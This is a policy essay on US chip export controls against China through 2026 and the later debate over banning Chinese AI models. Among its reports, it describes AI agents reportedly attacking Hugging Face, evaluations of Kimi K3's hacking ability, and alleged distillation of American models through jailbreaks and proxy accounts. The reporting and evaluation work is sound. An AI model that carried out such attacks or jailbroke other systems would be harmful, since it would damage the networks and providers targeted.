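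SMIC's earlier 7-nanometre chip is a more plausible trigger. TechInsights reported in July 2022, six months before the two governments agreed to act, that SMIC had made the chip with DUV machines. The Dutch rule could be a response to that chip, but it could also be a response to the American request, which officials had been making since 2021. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, spoke only in general terms about military uses and national security, as Tech Monitor reported. Beijing accused Washington of "coercing" other countries (Jiang, in *China’s semiconductor ambitions dealt fresh blow by new Dutch export rules*).

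There is good evidence that Washington put pressure on the Dutch. While they were finishing their rule, Washington was preparing to block sales of an older ASML machine, the NXT:1980Di, to selected Chinese plants on the basis of its American parts. The Dutch left that model out of their own controls, which suggests that they accepted part of the American case and resisted the rest to protect ASML's sales. Japan's reasons are harder to establish, though it too acted only after Washington had restricted American companies and the Dutch were ready to move.

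The Netherlands relied on an existing European provision that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan relied on a 1949 foreign trade act. Both could have acted earlier, so a lack of legal power doesn't explain why they waited until 2023.

### The December 2024 package

On 2 December 2024 BIS released its widest revision since 2022. Earlier rules had restricted AI processors but left China free to buy most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) those processors need. Huawei bought HBM, mainly from Samsung, for its Ascend AI chips. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by the analyst Dylan Patel that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

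The new limit applied to memory with a bandwidth of more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack. A 100-square-millimetre stack, for example, exceeds the limit above 330 gigabytes per second. In practice this allowed HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016, under strict conditions, and barred everything newer. Three companies dominate the market, two of them South Korean, and BIS used the foreign direct product rule to reach them.

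The new limit on HBM helped Nvidia because it did not apply to memory already fixed to a processor. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower chip for Chinese customers. It could keep selling the H20 with newer HBM, while its Chinese competitors lost their legal supply of that memory.

The package also covered more chipmaking tools. BIS said it wanted to make it harder to use multipatterning, the technique SMIC had used to produce Huawei's chips. This rule closely matches the Mate 60 Pro case, but it came fifteen months after the phone's release, and by then SMIC was also using the process to make Huawei's AI chips. Another provision required exporters to check whether an ordinary plant was connected to an advanced one. SMIC had joined two such plants with an overhead track that carried silicon wafers between them, so equipment sold to the ordinary plant could serve the advanced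 one.

BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. It left out CXMT, China's strongest maker of working memory and one of only two Chinese firms with a realistic prospect of producing advanced HBM. CXMT's output had grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. If capability gains had decided who was restricted, CXMT would have been near the top of the list. CSIS attributes the omission to the equipment industry, which had a very large customer in CXMT. According to an unconfirmed press report, the Japanese government had argued hard against the listing.

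### Warning time and the end of the administration

Chinese buyers had months to prepare. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the next controls would probably include HBM, and by early August, four months before the rule came out, Chinese companies were stockpiling huge amounts of it. CXMT had begun buying equipment for HBM production in February, shortly after American commentators named HBM as the logical next target.

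The delay weakened the restriction before it was issued. It also makes timing harder to study, because a jump in Chinese purchases just before a rule can look like the reason for the rule when buyers were actually responding to the expected rule. The same problem affects the 2023 controls, which newspapers described sixteen weeks before their release.

The US government could act quickly when it wanted to. In early November 2024, after news that TSMC had been making AI chips for companies fronting for Huawei, it ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips for AI use to China. The December package had no such clear trigger. The main gaps it addressed had been known for months or years, and no single Chinese advance that autumn explains its timing.

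The change of administration better explains the date. The package came 49 days before Donald Trump returned to office. BIS had revised the 2022 controls about once a year, and then issued four major rules in roughly six weeks, two in December and two in the second week of January. CSIS compares this with the first Trump administration, which also made major changes to chip controls in its final months. Officials who have worked on a rule for a year have a strong reason to finish it before their successors can shelve it. Huawei's reliance on foreign memory and SMIC's use of DUV machines better explain the package's content.

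One of the January rules, the AI Diffusion Rule, covered model weights as well as chips. It added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the control list and extended the foreign direct product rule to them. This was meant to prevent rivals from obtaining the weights of a leading American model, because they would then have the result of the training without needing the chips. The rule came out a week before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have prompted it.

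A rival's gains do not always lead to tighter controls. R1 was the most visible advance a Chinese AI developer had yet made, but within four months of its release the new administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

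## DeepSeek R1 and the reversals over Nvidia's H20 and H200

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and in DeepSeek's own tests it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the same kind. DeepSeek also published the trained parameters. Investors worried that developers would need fewer expensive chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 16 percent in the last week of January, according to Fortune (2025).

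Over the next twelve months the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then allowed sales of the far stronger H200. Chinese models kept improving throughout, so the episode is a test of whether a rival's gains lead to restrictions.

### What Washington made of R1

Some commentators concluded that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had built a leading model despite them. The House Select Committee on China (2025) rejected this in a letter to the national security adviser on 29 January. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, naming the American embargo on high-end chips as a major obstacle. They added that DeepSeek had relied on the H800, which Nvidia designed to stay just outside the 2022 limits, and concluded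 that BIS updated its controls too slowly.

Liang made his remark before R1, so it shows that the controls hurt his company but not how much. The H800 is better evidence. Nvidia could sell it to China until BIS banned those sales in October 2023, and chips delivered that year still worked in 2025. R1 is therefore a fair test of the 2022 rule but a poor test of the stricter rule that replaced it.

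Officials also began to investigate whether DeepSeek had bought banned chips through intermediaries in Singapore, Fortune reported. Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for Commerce Secretary, told senators on 29 January that Nvidia chips obtained by getting around the controls powered DeepSeek's model, and that this had to end.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's main request was for a control on the H20, a still-legal chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. They also asked for a crackdown on chips made for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. By Nvidia's published specifications, the H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, roughly a seventh of the H100's. But it reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100.

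Memory speed matters for inference because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the parameters in use. If those take up 40 gigabytes, a memory speed of 4,000 gigabytes per second allows at most 100 tokens a second in a single conversation, however fast the chip calculates. A model like R1 may write 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, which would take at least 50 seconds at that speed. The H20 was slow at training but good at inference, a strength that TPP does not capture.

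### The H20 letter

R1 increased Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered more of the chips to meet demand for DeepSeek's models. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) cites a report that Chinese firms bought $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, partly because they expected a ban. Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April, so a large part of the $16 billion was probably orders it never filled.

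In February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for a control on the H20. By early April officials had one ready. Sources told Feng and Allyn that it had been in preparation for months, and one blamed the delays partly on a loss of staff at BIS. Then Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where guests paid $1 million each. On 9 April Feng and Allyn reported that the White House had put the plan on hold after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres.

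That same day, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Either Feng and Allyn's sources were out of date or the White House had changed its mind again. On 14 April the government said the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia (2025) disclosed both messages in a stock market filing. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. BIS had dropped connection speed from its chip limits in 2023 but was now using it again. The Commerce Department put the same requirement on AMD's MI308.

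Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments, but it booked a loss of $4.5 billion, according to its May results (Nvidia, 2025).

The government's stated reason was that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. According to Nellis and Freifeld, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that Tencent had already put H20s into a site where it trained a large model, which very probably broke the supercomputer rule, and that DeepSeek's training machine probably broke the rule too. The Commerce Department's spokesperson cited only the president's directive to safeguard national and economic security.

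### Whether R1 caused the April measure

US officials were considering an export control on the H20 before DeepSeek released R1. In a Reuters report carried by Arab News in January 2025, three people said that the Biden administration had considered one. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said that high-level officials had discussed it "for more than half a year", and added, "DeepSeek highlights it." Ten days after R1's release, Bloomberg's *Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia's China sales* described the new administration's talks as in very early stages.

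The best argument that R1 triggered the H20 control is that Biden's officials had considered the control and not imposed it, even in their large package of export controls in December 2024, yet it was in force 79 days after R1's release. R1 gave members of both parties a concrete case to cite for restricting the chip. It also increased Chinese orders, so each month of delay would have let more chips reach China.

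The Trump administration's plans for export controls were broad enough that it might well have restricted the H20 without R1. Trump took office on the day of R1's release and ordered a review of the export control system that same day. By late February, according to Fortune (2025), his officials were also discussing limits on the maintenance of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools in China and tighter caps on chip exports worldwide. Neither idea was specific to DeepSeek.

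R1 also cannot explain why the plan was ready, then reportedly on hold, and then in force within about a week. The trade war is a more likely explanation. On 9 April Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent, and Feng and Allyn's sources had assumed that the trade war would soon extend to the H20. Most likely, R1 moved an old proposal up the agenda and the tariff fight determined when it took effect. This resembles Fearon's view of 1914, in which fear of a rival made leaders readier to act once a crisis had begun for other reasons. Internal drafts could show how much R1 hurried the work, but the government has not released them.

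### A ban in exchange for magnets, then for money

The H20 control lasted about three months. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. Lutnick, by then Commerce Secretary, linked the decision to a deal in which China resumed its sales of rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. Their statements are unusually direct support for the bargaining explanation, but officials had an incentive to describe a concession as a trade, and they had drafted the control before the tariff talks began. They may have imposed it for security reasons and only later found it useful in bargaining.

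In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling these chips in China, and said he had first asked for 20. The arrangement had legal problems because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Critics also asked how a payment could make a sale safe if the chip was dangerous. After Beijing discouraged purchases, Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025, so the government's share would have been less than $8 million.

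### The H200

The H200 is a different kind of concession from the H20 because its TPP is more than six times as high, about the same as that of the H100, the chip at the centre of the 2022 controls. Lutnick said in late November that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide himself, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). On 8 December, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for 25 percent, according to JD Supra.

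The government seems to have chosen its method of collecting the 25 percent to answer the legal objections raised in the summer. The January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples of the chips before they go to China. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through American customs to be tested. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the government also raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds. The money is therefore legally an import tax, though the chips enter the country only on their way to China.

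The rule's limit of 21,000 TPP is just above the roughly 20,900 that AMD reports for its MI325X. As in 2022, BIS fitted the numbers to existing American products.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also sets conditions for exporters. A company may send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers, and it must certify that the exports will not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places. The bureau kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so Alibaba would have a better chance of getting a licence for a site in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia.

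### Why controls loosened while Chinese models improved

Chinese developers released strong models shortly before both of the major concessions:

| American decision | Date | Earlier Chinese release |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for the H20 | 9 April 2025 | DeepSeek R1, 79 days before |
| Assurance of H20 licences | 14 July 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, 3 days before |
| Announcement of H200 sales | 8 December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2, 7 days before |

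The short gaps are not evidence of cause, because Chinese companies were releasing models so often that one would have preceded almost any date. But they do show that a strong new Chinese model does not always lead to tighter controls.

The trade truce explains part of the loosening. Trump and Xi agreed in 2025 that the United States would hold off new technology curbs in exchange for a steady flow of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. They later extended the truce to 10 January 2027. China's hold on rare earths gave it a chokepoint that American officials had to weigh against their own. But the truce did not oblige Trump to relax existing curbs, so it does not fully explain the H200 decision.

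Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months, arguing that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). This fits Chen and Evers's claim that high-value firms resist their own government's coercion. But Trump never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell its next-generation Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

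Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent. Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips write software for those chips, which makes it harder to switch to another supplier. Huawei then sells fewer chips and has less money to develop better ones, and Washington can still cut off the supply later. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made the official case when the January rule came out, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

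A former congressman writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that he voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He sees the same thing happening with AI chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

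Those figures are weak evidence against American controls, because for most of that half-year Washington was approving H200 sales and Beijing was holding them up. A government already steering its companies towards domestic chips will keep doing so whatever the United States offers. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in December 2025 that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published when BIS posted the rule a month later.

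The two sides differ mainly over whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Chinese factories could make as many chips as the country wanted, each H200 would take a sale from Huawei. If they can't, Huawei sells everything it makes anyway, and each H200 gives Chinese developers extra computing power. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told Feng and Allyn in 2025 that China could not yet produce the volume it needed. Black-market prices in late 2026 suggest that this was still true. One source in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* put the price of a server with eight H200s at more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times what it was a year earlier. Such a severe shortage supports the critics' case, at least until Chinese production catches up.

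### Licences without deliveries

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish the licence records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had applied to sell China 3.4 million AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). The approved chips amount to 1.5 times as many as Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026.

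Tencent and its subsidiary received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and the Hindustan Times. The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. The government therefore approved buyers that it had itself tied to the Chinese military, which complicates Kot's argument about distinguishability.

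The records still listed the large orders as "not shipped". In July 2026 deliveries remained negligible even as more buyers obtained licences (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China granted case by case (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of the H200s that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

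By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, CNA reported. Several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. In July, Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities for training but should use Chinese processors first for inference. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that did not need Washington's approval, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

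Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, and then stopped. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without explaining it, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales figure seems too low to account for the Hong Kong stockpile, since it would mean that the 600,000 chips sold for only $4,000 each. Nvidia may have recorded the revenue for much of the stock in other quarters or not at all, or the estimate of the stockpile may be too high.

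### Congress tries to take the decision back

Trump made the H200 decision largely alone, after members of both parties had tried to prevent such sales. In 2025 Jim Banks, a Republican senator, sponsored the Gain AI Act to give American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress dropped it from that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The January rule included part of the idea by requiring exporters to certify that American customers would not have to wait.

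The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Banks's next bill, the AI Overwatch Act, by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. As introduced, it would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, which Congress could block by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Because a president can veto a joint resolution, opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale that the president wanted.

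The version in the 2026 defence bill also bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Trump has repeatedly said he opposes such sales, so this provision would mostly write his existing policy into law and leave the H200 rules unchanged. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include a way to track their location or inventory. The Match Act would push allies to restrict chipmaking tools, and would apply American controls if talks failed. The Match Act's drafters later replaced a ban on servicing tools already in China with a licence requirement, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

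A scandal gave the bills momentum in November 2026. Huang resigned after admitting an extramarital affair with a Chinese businesswoman whose Singapore company was under investigation for export violations. American intelligence reportedly considers her a spy, which Beijing denies. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. The Democrats had also just won control of Congress. Senators from both parties cited the scandal when they called for the bills, but the Senate had already put all three in its version of the NDAA, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

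The administration had not endorsed the bills, although the White House added provisions to the Overwatch Act covering Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. In early December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to attach all three bills to the final defence package, Eastland reported. Congress still had to pass the package.

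## Kimi K3 and the American debate on banning Chinese models

While Congress argued over chips, officials in Washington also argued over the models that Chinese developers train on them. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3. Within a day K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, or building the parts of a website or app that users see. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Four days after the release, the press reported that the Trump administration was again considering limits on Chinese models. By early December the administration had not barred American companies from using K3 or any of its Chinese competitors.

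A ban on using Chinese models would deny the developer American customers, whereas a chip control denies it an input for training. The ban would slow the developer's research only to the extent that it lost money or standing as a result. Sanctions on the developer could cut off both customers and inputs. Officials discussed all of these measures, and an objection to one did not always apply to the others.

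### What K3 could do

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in images and up to a million tokens at a time, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even compressed to four bits each, the parameters fill 1,400 gigabytes, so a user would need at least ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Most Americans who use K3 therefore probably reach it through a company that hosts it.

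A week after the release, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested only K3's hacking ability.

The ExploitBench test measures how well a model can turn 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never achieved the most severe result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

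The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Completing the attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. CAISI also rates models' overall hacking ability on a scale where 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task. K3's rating has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench.

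The evaluators had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but customers get the models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the gap between what an ordinary criminal could do with K3 and with an American model is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the assessment as proof that the United States still led. People worried about Chinese models could have cited the same assessment, which showed that a model about to become freely downloadable could sometimes attack a weakly defended network from start to finish. American officials had disagreed in the same way over Huawei's phone chip in 2023.

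### How many months behind

Evaluators can measure in months how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which makes comparison easier than with test scores. They find the earlier closed model that an open-weight model roughly matches and count the time between the two releases. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute had not yet tested K3 this way.

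The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, which each model attempted five times. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been the best at hacking. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open-weight model and understates how far behind the next one is.

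CAISI's estimates of the lag in general ability are somewhat longer. It put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in May and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The article names Opus 4.6 as the American equivalent of GLM-5.2, as UK AISI did for the narrow tasks. Opus 4.6 came out only four months before GLM-5.2, so some of the difference between the two institutes may come from how they calculate the lag.

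In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had ever measured. The institute warned that its July estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China gave a partial answer in a joint report that November, writing that an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

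The committees' chairmen concluded that the United States could no longer assume a safe lead of six months in cybersecurity. But five months is within UK AISI's July range, so the lag may not have shrunk since the summer, although the models that anyone could download had become more skilled. The five-month estimate also came from a company that competes with Zhipu, though CAISI's parent agency had separately rated the new model the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

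### The accusation of distillation

American officials focused on how Chinese developers had improved their models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of extracting the abilities of American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation. New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes allegations that developers hid their identities behind proxy accounts and used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The administration promised to share intelligence with American companies and develop good practices against distillation. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that these measures would worry any Chinese laboratory.

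In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the United States could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. His threat would not have covered a Chinese company that built an equally strong model without American help.

Proof seemed closer on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (listed as Z.ai) had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation campaigns were "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

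Moonshot denied this for K3 and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). How much distillation helps depends on the stage of training. Pretraining builds a model's general abilities from trillions of tokens of text, so a few billion tokens extracted from another model would add little. Post-training refines how the model handles particular tasks, and a small amount of well-chosen data from a stronger model can help a great deal. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly affect post-training for interim releases. Moonshot could therefore be right about the main source of K3's improvement even if it also used the outputs of American models.

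No sanctions followed the advisory, although the government had publicly accused Moonshot of the conduct that Bessent had said could bring them. An advisory is not a legal finding, and the agencies may have meant it as a step towards one. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Washington had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, while American developers were tightening their own defences.

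### Proposals that officials dropped or held back

K3 revived a debate that began well before its release. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report of 20 July on the earlier proposals. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List. Its officials also circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain security powers against Chinese open models. A proposed executive order would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability if someone compromised them. Officials who feared these plans would harm innovation stopped them.

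By June 2026, a month before K3 came out, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

According to Axios, K3 increased concern in Washington, and several opponents of stricter controls had left the administration. Both changes favoured a ban, but officials now preferred to discourage Chinese models gradually, through government purchasing rules, security warnings and the threat of listing. One source called this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, by August some officials were suggesting that export controls on Chinese open models were imminent,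 and an industry campaign opposed them.

In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder idea, requiring American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Reuters' sources could not say whether the idea was gaining support (Reuters, carried by NDTV as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*).

Two days later, on 20 November, the House committees published the results of an investigation they had begun in April, before K3. They had written to three American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Moonshot's Kimi, and Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its Cursor coding tool, on a version of Kimi. The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and from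 sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

| Proposal | Known history | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List for Chinese AI laboratories | Commerce review in 2025; panel approval of DeepSeek by June 2026 | Held back |
| Supply-chain rules against Chinese open models | Commerce drafts before July 2026 | Dropped |
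| Liability for American hosts | Draft idea before July 2026 | Dropped |
| Sanctions over distillation | Bessent's threat, July 2026 | Not imposed |
| Compulsory disclosure by American users | Reported on 18 November 2026 | Under discussion |
| Ban in federal systems | House report, 20 November 2026 | Recommended; an earlier order already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies |

The US Commerce Department put a Singapore unit of Alibaba on the Entity List on 23 November, but over suspected chip diversion, as Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba denied diverting chips.

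### Why officials stopped short of a ban

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. UK AISI points out that users can remove a published model's safeguards and run copies unmonitored on private machines. A ban would bind law-abiding American companies, but criminals and foreign users would still have the files. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on business use would not have prevented those breaches.

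The chairmen were more worried about dependence. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to replace, years after the first warnings. Models are harder to trace, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into other products. Each year of use makes a ban more expensive, which is a reason to act early. That reason doesn't depend on the next Chinese model being a breakthrough, so it was as good in 2025 as after K3.

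The Chinese models were cheaper, however. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These figures use advertised prices, and the institute ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

In mid-2026, Chinese models handled roughly 61 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers rent models. OpenRouter probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because large customers of OpenAI and Anthropic often buy directly from those companies. Airbnb said its AI ran "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it used a few Chinese models through American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese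 AI use*. Reuters reported in September that a federal website for searching proposed regulations also used an Alibaba model.

American companies were divided, which complicates Chen and Evers's claim that a dominant power's leading firms oppose economic coercion. Nvidia loses sales under a chip control, but OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers from a ban on cheap competitors. Sources told Axios that major AI companies or their allies had proposed restrictions on open models to officials every few months. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, publicly accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". The users of cheap models and the officials who shared Sacks's view prevailed, at least until December.

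Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, argued after K3's release that open-weight models slow AI development by discouraging investment in the most advanced systems. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, disputes this and recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used open-weight models to fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

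The existing legal tools were also poorly suited to banning Chinese models. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company, but a user can download published weights without sending the company anything. Zhipu was already on the list when it released its most capable models. American export law had also not restricted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that the January 2025 rule on model weights excluded them.

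Sanctions would have more effect on developers that charge for their models. The House chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which would give the Treasury a transaction it could prohibit. The supply-chain powers were even better suited than sanctions to a ban on use, and Commerce had drafted rules under them. Officials dropped those drafts out of concern for innovation, so legal difficulty alone does not explain the outcome.

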